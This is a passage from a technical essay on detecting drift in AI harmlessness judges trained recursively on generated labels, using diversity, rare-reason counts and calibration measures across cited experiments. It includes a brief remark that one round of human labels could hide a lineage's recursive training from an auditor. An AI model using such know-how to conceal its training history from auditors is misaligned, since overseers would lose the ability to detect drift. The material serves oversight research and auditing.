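| 0% | 2.31 | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 2.14 | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | Below 2.31 | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 2.18 | 0.142 | 0.579 |

Reviews of the same paper became steadily more alike as the generated share of the training data rose. Across papers, more than 80% of the fall in diversity had already happened at 33%. Ratings were more concentrated at 33% than at 100%, with 43.3% of them 6s and 8.9% 3s, compared with 40.0% and 11.2% at 100%. An entropy of 2.31 bits is equivalent to using five ratings equally often, and the corresponding figures are 4.4 ratings at 33% and 4.5 at 100%. An auditor therefore could not use the fall in rating entropy to estimate how much of the training data a model had written.

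The rating entropy is pooled, so it does not show which kind of spread fell. Another result suggests that reviewers distinguished less between papers. When the official rating was 3, the successor trained only on official reviews gave a 5 or 6 in 54.7% of cases, and the one trained only on generated reviews did so in 68.5%. Exact matches for these ratings fell from 36.0% to 21.8%, so the narrowing had made the reviewers worse at identifying weak papers.

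A standard measure of error showed almost none of this change. The average distance between a successor's rating and the mean official rating was 1.146 points with no generated reviews and 1.152 with only generated reviews, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ho and colleagues do not report mean ratings. The shift from 3s to 6s may have raised the mean, so the experiment does not show spread falling while the average stays fixed.

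They then added a second step, continuing one lineage from the successor trained on 0% generated reviews and another from the successor trained on 33%. Each successor wrote new reviews, and the researchers trained the next reviewers on mixtures with the same four shares of generated reviews. The two lineages were almost equally diverse when the new training data were entirely official. When the data included generated reviews, the lineage with earlier exposure wrote reviews of the same paper that were closer together, by 3.0% at a share of 33%, 5.1% at 66% and 7.9% at 100%. Each lineage trained on reviews by its own predecessor, so the gap could come from the starting model, the reviews it wrote, or both.

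If harmlessness judges behave similarly, one round of human labels could restore a judge's spread and conceal that earlier models in its lineage were trained on generated labels. An auditor who tested only the latest judge would then find nothing unusual.

Low spread in a single model is also weak evidence of recursion. Before any training on reviews, the original Llama model had a rating entropy of 1.53 bits and a distance of 0.075 between reviews of the same paper, both far below the figures for the reviewer trained entirely on generated reviews. The informative comparison is with a matched successor trained on official reviews, which few developers would have unless they planned for it.

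Even within peer review, the study has several limits. It used one model family and two recursive steps. Its error figures come from generating reviews three times with each model, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Differences between embeddings may partly reflect style, and some official reviews may have been written with AI help. The measures can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers steered the model's internal activations to try to restore diversity, spread increased across papers but decreased among reviews of the same paper.

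### A change that the mean does reveal

Some recursive changes are easy to see without measuring spread. In an early experiment, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University used one 8-billion-parameter model in three roles. As an actor it answered prompts, as a judge it scored the answers out of 5, and as a "meta-judge" it decided which of two judgments of the same answer was better. The researchers then trained the next version of the judge on the preferred judgments.

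The model judged each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers chose the answer whose scores varied most and trained the judge on the judgments of that answer. This concentrates training on the cases where the judge is least certain. For a harmlessness judge, many of those cases would be contested items.

When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. The researchers tested the judge on answers from the original model so that the answers stayed the same in every round. After two rounds, the mean score it gave them had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7.

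A developer who tracked only the mean would have noticed this change but missed the one in the ten-item example. The process resembles selection by a scorer with a preference, which pushes every item in the same direction. Voting can push items in opposite directions, so its effects can cancel out in the mean.

A mean close to the top of the scale also limits the spread. On a scale from 0 to 5, scores with a mean of m can have a variance of at most m(5 − m). As the judge's mean rose from 4.1 to 4.7, this maximum fell by 62%, from 3.69 to 1.41. Yet the judge started using more distinct scores, including 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers. By that count, its judgments would have seemed to be growing more varied. Its agreement with GPT-4 on which of two answers was better also rose slightly over the two rounds, from 51.5% to 55.1%.

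Later work on self-rewarding models has studied the answers more than the distribution of the judge's scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds on pairs of its own best- and worst-scored answers. The score gap between the two shrank ninefold. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the answers in this comparison, so the gap narrowed because the answers had become more alike. A developer who monitored a judge only on an assistant's live output could see the same fall in spread and wrongly attribute it to the judge. Testing the judge on fixed anchor items rules out changes in the answers as the cause.

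*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of self-rewarding training, in which a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. Each update maximises this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current model. The exact solution raises every probability to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the power is 2 and the model is a judge choosing between two verdicts, a probability of 0.40 falls to 0.31 after one update, 0.16 after two and 0.04 after three. Lowering the temperature involves the same calculation, but training makes the change permanent and each round repeats it.

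Fu and colleagues treat this concentration as an improvement. They track the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer, and regard a lower value as a sign of stability. That is reasonable for questions with one right answer if the model already gives that answer the highest probability. In the ten-item example, the first judge scores 1.30 and its descendant scores 1.04, so the hardened descendant would count as the more stable judge.

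## Checking whether rare verdicts and rare reasons survive

Averages and measures of spread may barely move when a judge loses a rare verdict or reason, so the developer has to count the tail directly. What to count depends on the label format:

- With two verdicts, the tail is the less popular verdict on each contested item. In the ten-item example, the first judge gave the minority verdict 40% of the time on the four contested prompts and its descendant gave it 7.5% of the time.
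- On a rating scale, the tail is the lowest and highest ratings. It is best to count the two ends separately, since a loss at one can offset a gain at the other. In the peer-review experiment by Ho and colleagues, the share of 3s nearly halved, while rating entropy fell by less than 6%.
- With harm categories, the tail is the categories that the judge seldom assigns, such as copyright infringement.
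- With written reasons, the tail is the considerations that few judgments mention, such as a broken promise.

A judge's errors on a small category can spread well beyond the items it labelled. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used AI judges' verdicts as the reward for training small models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, and neither its overall accuracy nor its abstention rate revealed the loss. When Yue and Vance changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, refusals rose from 5% to 90%. Harm categories might behave the same way, although the experiment did not involve them.

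### Why entropy can stay level

Entropy depends on both how many rare reasons a judge has and how evenly it uses its common ones, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. In this invented example, a judge loses five of its nine reasons.

| | First judge | Later judge |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the four common reasons | 50%, 25%, 12%, 8% | 25% each |
| Shares of the five rare reasons | 1% each | 0% |
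| Entropy (bits) | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Number of reasons in use | 9 | 4 |

Ecologists have the same difficulty with rare species and use a family of measures called Hill numbers. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* defines the Hill number of order q as (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)), where pᵢ is the share of species i. A value of 4 means the community is as diverse as one with four equally common species. Order 0 counts every species once, however rare. Order 1 is another form of entropy, and order 2 gives the most weight to common species. In the example, order 0 falls from 9 to 4, order 1 stays at about 4, and order 2 rises from 3 to 4. A developer who reported only order 2 would conclude that the judge had become more diverse.

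Order 0 detects the loss, but it depends heavily on sample size. If a judge gives a reason 1% of the time, a sample of 100 judgments has a 37% chance of not containing it. A developer who listed the rare reasons in one sample and looked for them in the next would find many missing even if the judge had not changed. Taking the list from human judgments or a separate sample is safer.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, explain why taking equally large samples does not solve the problem. A narrow model may show nearly everything it has to offer in 200 answers, while a varied one still has rare answers that the sample missed. The comparison then makes the two look more alike than they are. Their remedy is to estimate each sample's coverage, which is the share of the model's output made up of answers that the sample already contains. If n is the sample size, f₁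 the number of answers seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Suppose a sample of 200 reasons from the first judge includes 12 that appear once and 6 that appear twice. Its coverage is 94%, so reasons missing from the sample account for about 6% of what the judge writes. Suppose a sample of 200 reasons from the later judge includes 4 that appear once and 4 that appear twice, which gives 98% coverage. The developer would then shrink the later judge's sample at random until its coverage also fell to 94%, and compare the two samples.

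Wright and colleagues used this method on 70 million factual claims written by 27 models about 155 topics. Diversity rose between late 2022 and 2025 in most model families, although every model remained less diverse than a set of web search results. This is evidence against assuming that each new release will be narrower than the last, though the study measured factual claims rather than moral reasons. Larger models were also less diverse than smaller ones, so replacing a judge with a bigger one could make rare verdicts and reasons less common even without recursive training.

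### How many labels a rare verdict needs

Suppose that a verdict's frequency falls from p₁ to p₂ between two judges. A standard test at the 5% level (two-sided) has an 80% chance of detecting the fall if each judge supplies about this many independent labels:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 5% to 2%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 labels per generation.

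A developer may instead find no cases in n labels. The chance of this, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 5% when the true rate p is 3/n, so zero cases in 100 labels are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which nobody has a particular side effect, because the drug may still cause it.

| Fall in frequency | Labels per generation to detect the fall | Labels without a single case needed to put the rate below the later figure |
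|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 432 | 60 |
| 5% to 2% | 585 | 150 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,315 | 300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 | 600 |

Estimating one judge's rate precisely also takes many observations. According to *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, if the true rate is 5%, it takes 312 observations to expect a 95% upper limit of 7.5%, and 1,564 to lower that limit to 6%.

All these figures assume independent labels. Ten runs on each of 59 prompts produce 590 labels, but a privacy objection might appear in nearly every run on three of the prompts and never on the other 56, so the evidence about privacy would come from only three prompts. A common correction multiplies the required number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same prompt. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises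 from 585 labels to about 2,165. Giving both judges the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, and the bootstrap over items shows how much uncertainty remains.

Tracking many rare reasons at once creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% when nothing has changed. Dividing the threshold by 20 fixes this, but detecting a fall from 5% to 2% then takes more labels, about 1,110. Another option is to combine some rare reasons, chosen in advance, and test their total. Ten reasons at 1% each make up 10% of judgments, and detecting a halving of that total takes 432 labels, compared with 4,670 for a single reason. This test would miss the loss of one reason if another in the group replaced it.

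Writing prompts that call for the rare reason often reduces the number of labels needed to detect its decline. If prompts about privacy used to draw the objection 50% of the time, a fall to 20% takes only about 36 labels to detect, although it is the same proportional fall as from 5% to 2%. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to build such sets of prompts by generating short moral scenarios that vary both the kind of moral concern and the social setting, from close relationships to distant ones. A morally sensitive model should identify much the same concerns in two scenarios with the same moral structure. If a judge used to object to invasions of privacy by both strangers and employers but now objects only to those by strangers, the reason has survived in only some of the settings where it used to appear.

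For a binary verdict, the developer can avoid most of this sampling by reading the judge's token probabilities. Written reasons still require it.

### How narrow AI moral judgments already are

The best evidence on rare verdicts and rare reasons together comes from the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. Users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and others reply with a verdict and a reason.

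Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because models have trained on a lot of Reddit text, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's usual style, then asked it three times whether the result still resembled a post from the forum. They kept the 7.2% that it never flagged, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each.

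Rewriting also reduced a bias towards the narrator. On the original posts, models matched people well when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but much less well when over 90% opposed them. After rewriting, models matched people about equally well in both cases.

The researchers then asked ten models for a verdict and a reason, repeating each dilemma once for every human judgment. They measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. At a temperature of 1, the average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models. A council that combined answers from all the models had a slightly smaller gap of 0.22. Setting the temperature to zero widened GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.25 to 0.34.

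The models came close to the human shares when at least 90% of people agreed. Near an even split, the gap between model and human shares rose to about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for the council. Sampling alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10 between two random sets of 32 answers drawn from the same even split. A model that always gave the same verdict on a dilemma would be off by at least 0.40 where the human majority is below 60%. The GPT models' gap was much closer to 0.40 than to zero. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often defaulted to one verdict.

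It is less clear which verdict the models were neglecting. The preprint, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), has the same main results as the published paper, but only the preprint states that the models usually defaulted to "Acceptable". In the preprint, 63% of human comments side with the narrator and 27% do not, but the published paper reverses these figures. A developer who wanted to know which verdict was at risk would have to recount the data.

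To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used a separate model to extract the moral values in each explanation. They grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, and five people revised the groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

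The average entropy of the values cited for a dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, a difference of about a fifth. The gap was much larger for values outside the top ten, which made up 18.4% of mentions by models and 64.8% by people. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the entropy figures are averages over single dilemmas and the shares cover the whole dataset. But a developer who saw only the entropy would probably underestimate how rarely models cited less common values.

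The study's list of the values that models most neglect is less reliable. It begins with inclusivity, which people mentioned 41% more often than models did. But the top-ten shares imply that at least one value's share of human mentions was more than three times its share of model mentions, so the list may be based on raw counts from explanations of different lengths. Four of its ten entries, including protection and prosperity, are also missing from the published list of values.

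Russo and colleagues tested models at a single point in time and did not train one on another's judgments, so the narrowness they found is not evidence of drift. Prompting the models with values taken from human explanations, a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling, restored much of the variety.

Some of the narrowness may come from how the researchers questioned the models. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans and compared several ways of recovering the distribution of those ratings from four models. Asking a model the same question 500 times was consistently among the weakest methods. Asking for the spread of human opinion, or for the share of people choosing each rating, generally worked better, which agrees with Ni and colleagues' results on contested items.

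### What the Reddit sample can support

The human judgments come from people who chose to comment on an English-language forum, and Russo and colleagues warn that the values probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. Commenters can also read earlier replies before writing, so 32 comments may contain less information than 32 separate interviews. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, which studied the same forum, added a sample of 510 people chosen to match the US census because Reddit users might not be representative. It also points out that the forum's question is literally about a person's character rather than whether an act was wrong.

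A less obvious problem is that people judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten ones. Russo and colleagues checked the rewriting by asking 100 people factual questions, such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. Answers about the rewritten posts matched the most common answer about the originals 86% to 92% of the time. The researchers did not ask for moral verdicts, so the rewriting may still have removed a detail or tone that had divided the commenters.

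These faults matter less for comparing judges within a lineage, which would all face the same rewritten text and the same human shares.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Reasons can differ even when verdicts agree. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgments. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each item. For three of the five item types, the people and models also chose their reasons from the same fixed lists.

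Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. The models' reasons differed most from people's on items about excuses. In one, a driver claims not to owe a toll because the car is stolen. Every person and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across these items, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle (26.9%), and the models cited it far less.

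Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judgments of the same item as the number of principles cited in both, divided by the number cited in at least one. On everyday wrongdoing, the overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. Much of the difference between models and people is therefore also found between one person and another. The models' similarity to each other is more striking, and is a reason for caution about replacing a varied group of raters with a panel of models.

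The human figures come from five annotators with a broadly Central European background, and the study compares models from different companies, not successive generations. But it does show that agreement on verdicts is a poor guide to agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the human mix than Claude's was.

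### Who should classify the reasons

In that study, each model picked its own reason from the list. This is reasonable for comparing models once, but risky for comparing generations. A judge that no longer distinguishes privacy from general harm might still write "this would reveal where she lives" but label it "harm", so the count of privacy reasons would fall even though the objection had survived. A judge might also keep choosing "privacy" from a list after it had stopped raising the issue unprompted.

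Using another model from the same lineage has a similar weakness. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* compares having one model grade another's moral sensitivity to letting students "mark each other's homework". A large panel of models may not help either. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether other models' labels were valid. They unanimously recognised about 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels.

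A developer can keep the classification independent as follows:

1. Before training the second judge, write a list of reasons based on human explanations, with a definition and examples for each. Include "other".
2. Ask every judge to explain its verdict in its own words, without showing it the list.
3. Mix explanations from all generations together and remove anything that identifies the judge.
4. Have people classify them, allowing several reasons per explanation. If that costs too much, use one frozen classifier from outside the lineage and have people check a sample that contains plenty of rare reasons.
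5. Read the explanations marked "other", since some apparent new reasons may be errors.

When the classifier or the list changes, the developer has to reclassify the old explanations too. Otherwise, a change in the classifier could look like a change in the judge.

The check in Step 4 matters because even small classifier errors can distort the measured frequency of rare reasons. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of privacy objections and wrongly reports a privacy objection in 2% of the other explanations. A true fall from 5% to 2% would appear as a fall from 5.9% to 3.6%, and detecting it would take about 1,290 explanations per judge instead of 585. If the judge stopped raising privacy altogether, the classifier would still report it in 2% of explanations.

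As a separate test, the developer can give every generation of the judge the same human-written explanations and ask it which reasons they contain. A judge that never raises privacy itself but still recognises it in these explanations has lost less than one that also fails to recognise it.

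## Measuring confidence where there is no agreed answer

A judge can keep all its rare verdicts and reasons and still become too sure of the common ones. To detect this, a developer has to compare the judge's confidence with a reference, usually a set of correct answers. Contested items have no correct answers, so developers usually use the majority verdict instead. That can make an overconfident judge look better calibrated than the judge it replaced.

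### Expected calibration error

The most widely used measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which takes four steps to calculate:

1. For each item, note the judge's more likely verdict and the probability the judge gives it. That probability is the judge's confidence.
2. Sort the items into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7.
3. In each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the fraction of correct verdicts.
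4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items.

If there are N items and bin b contains n_b of them, then:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, then gives 300 with an average confidence of 0.7 and gets 210 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.025.

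In the ten-item example, both judges agree with the human majority on every item. If the majority verdict counts as correct, accuracy is 1 in every bin, and the ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. Average confidence is 0.81 for the first judge and 0.964 for the later one, so the ECE falls from 0.19 to 0.036. By this measure, the later judge is about five times better calibrated, even though the average distance from the human shares rises from 0.02 for the first judge to 0.154 for the later one.

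| Measure | Judge that copies the human shares | First judge | Later judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority verdict | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Brier score against the majority verdict | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.003 |
| Average distance from the human shares | 0 | 0.02 | 0.154 |
| Brier score against individual people's verdicts | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.168 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability of "harmful" and the label, which is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". Lower scores are better. Unlike ECE, it is a *proper* score, meaning that a judge does best on average by giving the true frequency of the label. But if 60 people in 100 call an item harmful, its majority label is always "harmful", so a judge does best under a proper score by giving a probability of 1. The later judge has the worst Brier score only when the labels are individual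 people's verdicts.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on real data from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset concentrates on sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators. For example, when one sentence described a woman making a design on a loom and the other said she was sewing, people split almost evenly among the three answers.

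On one part of ChaosNLI, a hypothetical classifier that copied the human shares exactly had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14, although its probabilities differed from the human shares by 0.26 on average. *Temperature scaling*, which adjusts a trained model's confidence using a single fitted parameter, lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03 but its average distance from the human shares only to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer items.

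Fitting a temperature to majority labels can make a model's probabilities match the spread of annotators' judgments less closely. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with two clear groups of points and a third on which annotators would split 70–30. The majority label in the third group never varied, so greater certainty always improved the fit there. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which sharpened the probabilities. Calibration error against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while error against labels drawn from the full annotator distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

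On ChaosNLI, where the model started out severely overconfident, calibrating to majority labels did help. For a larger version of RoBERTa, fitting a temperature to the majority labels reduced error against randomly drawn human labels from 27.8% to 10.6%. Fitting it to the share of people who chose each label reduced the error to 3.2%.

### Comparing a judge with people item by item

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that use the human shares directly:

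- *Distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the judge's probabilities and the human shares. With two verdicts, it is simply the gap between the judge's probability of "harmful" and the human share.
- *Entropy error* is the entropy of the judge's probabilities minus that of the human shares. It is negative when the judge is more certain than people's division would justify.
- *Ranking agreement* is the fraction of items on which the judge's probabilities put the verdicts in the same order as the human shares do.

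In the ten-item example, ranking agreement is perfect for both judges, so it does not detect the hardening. The average entropy error goes from almost zero to −0.36 bits but, like the measures of spread, it cannot detect a reversal. Distance detects both changes but does not show whether the judge became more or less certain, so it makes sense to report it together with entropy error. Another drawback of distance is that, on a rating scale, it counts a move from 1 to 2 the same as one from 1 to 5.

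A distance is hard to interpret without knowing how close a judge could realistically get. To find out, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated their shares as the output of an ideal classifier, then repeated this to make a second one. The two ideal classifiers had nearly identical error distributions. Measured by KL divergence, RoBERTa's error distribution was more than 150 times as far from theirs as theirs were from each other, and temperature scaling barely changed this. For an anchor set, the split-half check on the raters gives a similar benchmark.

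Measuring distance requires many ratings per item, but one rating per item can be enough to check for overconfidence across a whole set. When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature for the larger RoBERTa using one randomly chosen human label per item, the error was 2.8%, about as low as with the full shares. A single label is a poor estimate of the share on its item, but these estimation errors average out over a large set.

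However, ECE against individual verdicts can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge gives the majority verdict a probability of 0.8 on all ten items in the example. On average, 81% of people agree with that verdict, so the judge's ECE would be only about 0.01. But it would be underconfident by 0.15 on the six clear items and overconfident by 0.20 on the four contested ones, for an average distance of 0.17, which is worse than the hardened judge's. Reporting results separately for clear and contested items would reveal both errors.

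### Human shares are not moral truth

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that Baan and colleagues define the right level of confidence in an answer as the share of annotators who choose it. If raters make independent mistakes, a majority is much more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, when each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. A judge that gave the majority answer a probability of 0.60 would be badly underconfident.

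The objection is sound for questions that have an answer, such as whether a written policy covers film piracy. For these, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes vote shares as calibrated if, among all questions on which 60% of people choose the leading option, that option is correct 60% of the time. A developer could test this by collecting items with a 60–40 split and having policy specialists settle each one. If the majority was right on 90% of them, a confidence of 0.90 would be justified.

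Nobody can run this test on whether piracy is harmful, at least when careful raters who understand the facts still disagree. Adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides. The developer should therefore compare the model's confidence with its correctness on the policy question, and with the share of human raters who gave each answer on the value question.

Even on the value question, the human share describes a particular group. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one population's shares are not universally correct and that a single sample may contain groups with different views. If two groups are the same size, and 20% of one and 80% of the other call a prompt harmful, the combined share of 0.50 describes neither group. A whole population can also be wrong about a moral question, and a judge that matched its shares would repeat the mistake.

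A developer can still use frozen human shares to detect drift, but can't tell from any calibration measure whether the judges drifted towards better moral judgments.

### Temperature and discrimination

A single calibration figure combines two properties that can change independently. One is the overall level of confidence, which Sumit and colleagues call temperature because rescaling a model's probabilities can correct it. The other is discrimination, or whether the model is more confident when it is right. If a judge is 99% confident in every verdict, lowering its confidence to 80% won't help anyone tell the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

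The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. On contested items, a verdict can count as "right" if it matches a randomly chosen person's verdict. Both judges in the ten-item example then have an AUROC of 0.77, as does a judge that copies the human shares. The hardened judge's discrimination is intact because it is still more confident on the clear items than on the contested ones.

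However, a single temperature could not repair the hardening. A temperature of 1.56 would return confidence on the clear items from 0.99 to 0.95, but confidence on the contested items would still be 0.80 to 0.87, although only 60% of people agree with the verdict. Even the best temperature reduces the average distance from the human shares only from 0.154 to about 0.09, because the contested items hardened more than the clear ones. Describing hardening as a change in temperature can therefore understate the change in the contested items, which matter most.

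The two properties moved in opposite directions in one experiment on mathematics. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains a model only on those of its own solutions that reach the right final answer. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right (AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.765), but its confidence matched its actual accuracy less closely (ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.273).

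The paper's results are mixed, although it presents overconfidence as a general downside of this kind of training. ECE rose in three of the six models tested and fell in the other three, and the change exceeded 0.023 only in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

### What five rounds of self-training changed

The most detailed measurements of diversity and calibration over several generations come from a question-answering experiment by Sumit and colleagues. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on its own answers to the same 3,000 factual questions in every round and then gave it a multiple-choice exam.

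Ordinary ECE was almost useless because the model was so overconfident at the start. Its average confidence was 0.963 and its accuracy 0.573, so its confidence had little room to rise, and ECE increased by only 0.015 after five rounds. ECE would also have improved with any change that made the model less certain, whether or not its confidence became more informative.

The researchers therefore first calibrated the original model by fitting a temperature on half of the test questions. They applied the same temperature after the fifth round and measured confidence minus accuracy on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The table shows averages over three runs.

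| Measure | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Confidence minus accuracy, using the original temperature | About 0 | +0.049 |

Accuracy and AUROC changed little, and the change in AUROC was within the noise in every run. Average precision, which also measures discrimination but gives extra weight to the most confident answers, fell clearly in all three runs. A developer who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers relies on the confident answers being right.

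The practical damage was still modest. After five rounds, ECE was 0.090 with the original temperature and 0.089 with the temperature refitted on correct answers. The study's original hypothesis was that calibration would deteriorate before accuracy. The planned test supported this in one run and was inconclusive in the other two. The researchers drew the distinction between temperature and discrimination after seeing the data, so it needs testing in a new experiment.

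### Why a model's own samples need not sharpen it

It may seem obvious that a model trained on its own answers will become more confident in them, but Sumit and colleagues give a short argument that it need not. The two-verdict version is easiest to follow. Let p be the judge's probability of "harmful", and let z be the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a label of 1 ("harmful") or 0 ("harmless"), the standard loss pushes z in proportion to the label minus p. If the judge draws the label from its own probabilities, the label is 1 with probability p, so the average push is:

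p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(0 − p) = 0

When p is 0.40, 40% of the labels push z up with a strength of 0.6, and 60% push it down with a strength of 0.4. The two cancel out. The same holds for a model that can give any number of answers y, because their probabilities always add up to 1:

average of ∇ log p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. The result describes only the average movement. A particular sample will still move the model one way or the other, which is the drift caused by sampling a finite number of labels. The argument also requires exact samples from the current model, and the experiment departed from this in two ways.

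First, the model trained on each answer twice. Suppose a judge starts with p = 0.40 on a prompt, draws one verdict, and moves its log-odds z by the label minus p each time it trains on that verdict. After one pass, p is 0.55 if the verdict was "harmful" and 0.31 if it was "harmless", and the expected within-item spread, p(1 − p), falls from 0.240 to 0.227. A second pass on the same verdict takes p to 0.66 or 0.25 and the spread to 0.202, so it removes about twice as much spread as the first. If the judge drew a new verdict for the second pass, the spread would fall only to 0.217. Reusing the old verdict removes more spread because the judge has already moved towards it, so it is no longer a fair sample.

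Second, the researchers used top-p sampling, a common setting, with a threshold of 0.95. At each word, it keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and discards the rest. If the top option alone reaches 0.95, the model always chooses it. This happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds, so sampling removed even more variety from the sharper model. With this setting, a judge that gave one-word verdicts would lose rare verdicts before contested ones, because it would never return a minority verdict with a probability of 5% or less but would still return one with a probability of 40% at the normal rate.

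To separate the two causes, Sumit and colleagues changed one element at a time and measured the entropy of the generated answers.

| Training in each round | Share of entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| All answers twice, top-p sampling | 79.5% | 3 |
| All answers twice, exact sampling | 85.6% | 1 |
| Half of the answers twice, top-p sampling | 88.1% | 3 |
| All answers once, top-p sampling | 94.4% | 3 |
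| All answers once, exact sampling | 100.3% | 1 |

Training on half of the answers twice takes as many steps as training on all of them once, but it led to about twice as much entropy loss per round. Repetition therefore increases entropy loss even when the number of training steps is the same. The last row matches the prediction of the zero-gradient argument, but it comes from a single run. In that run, the model also became underconfident on the exam questions, by 0.073 relative to its calibrated start. Stable entropy in a model's training answers thus does not guarantee stable confidence in another format, so a developer should measure a judge's confidence in the format the judge uses in practice.

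The zero-gradient argument applies to contested verdicts as well as facts, because it doesn't depend on any answer being right. The measured effects are less transferable, because they come from one small model trained on trivia and tested on exam questions. A pipeline for training harmlessness judges could make their probabilities sharper faster if it kept only the most likely verdict and trained on it for several passes.

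### Overconfidence in other self-improvement loops

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also report growing overconfidence when models criticise and revise their own answers over several rounds. They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. High-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first.

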